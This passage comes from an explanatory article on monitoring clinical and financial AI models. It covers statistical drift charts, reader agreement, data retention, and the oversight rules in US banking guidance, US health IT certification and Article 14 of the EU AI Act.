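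The system kept a separate CUSUM chart for every finding that each tool could report. Each chart compared how often the tool reported the finding with the rate expected for patients of that age and sex, and signalled if the odds seemed to have doubled or halved. At the first trust, one tool's charts signalled for three findings and the other's for one. The researchers set the charts so that about one in 20 would signal by chance, so some of these four signals may have been false.

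This method is fast and cheap because the team doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But it measures how often a tool reports a finding, not how often the tool is right. If a tool began missing some real tumours and reporting an equal number of false ones, its rate of findings would stay within the limits. The team would still need outcomes, or expert checks of a sample, to calculate PPV.

Luis and colleagues also tracked how often readers accepted the tools' results. Agreement stayed level at one trust. At the other, where junior doctors did the reviews alongside their normal duties, it rose from about 71% in the first session to about 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted trend. The doctors may have been learning when to rely on the tool or becoming less careful, and nobody can tell which without the correct answers. Each trust had only four readers, and none of their agreement rates crossed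 the control limits.

The study's monitoring system deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the researchers didn't extract the second trust's data in time, so they lost its results for image quality and tool behaviour. With the same limit, a hospital investigating a decline that began three months ago would no longer have the data from when it started. Hospitals should therefore decide before launch how long to keep monitoring data. The study shows that such monitoring is feasible, but it doesn't show that it makes patients safer. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the system.

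### What the rules require

US banking regulators come closest to addressing merged figures. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on April 17, recommends assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk here covers the ways models depend on each other or share data, assumptions or methods, so that one fault could affect several at once. It is not an average. A bank therefore needs each model's own record as well as a view of what the models have in common.

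The guidance also recommends keeping an inventory of models, continuing to monitor models bought from suppliers, and deciding whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model that moves outside its limits. However, it isn't enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, but it covers other kinds of AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from one of the other two regulators, promises a request for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

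The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, so the guidance might not cover a dashboard's summary figure even when it covers every model behind that figure. Given JPMorgan's spreadsheet error, a bank would be unwise to leave the figure unchecked.

In US healthcare, suppliers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool in it since January 2025, including its intended use, training data, validation and known risks. A new federal rule removes this requirement, along with suppliers' duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a healthcare AI blog. The rule's main effective date is December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from Congress's auditor.

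*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the federal health IT office (ONC), proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software. The final rule removes 14. It still drops the AI disclosures, as Pennic (2026) also reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that the cost discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the FDA, which regulates drugs and devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and govern the tools, not clinicians at the bedside. Both sides may be right about who reads the disclosures, but the office's argument about safety is weaker for the many prediction tools that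 the FDA doesn't review.

Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with every update. They can also record which outputs staff reverse. The post gives an example from Texas, where Medicare tested AI for deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. The AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after people reviewed them. The reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals, which nobody would know if Medicare had recorded only the final decisions.

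In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. The article requires overseers to be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. The date it takes effect depends on the kind of high-risk system, so a hospital needs to check the date for each of its models.

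Article 14 doesn't specify how a dashboard should present several systems, but an overseer who sees only a merged score can hardly understand each system's limits. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.
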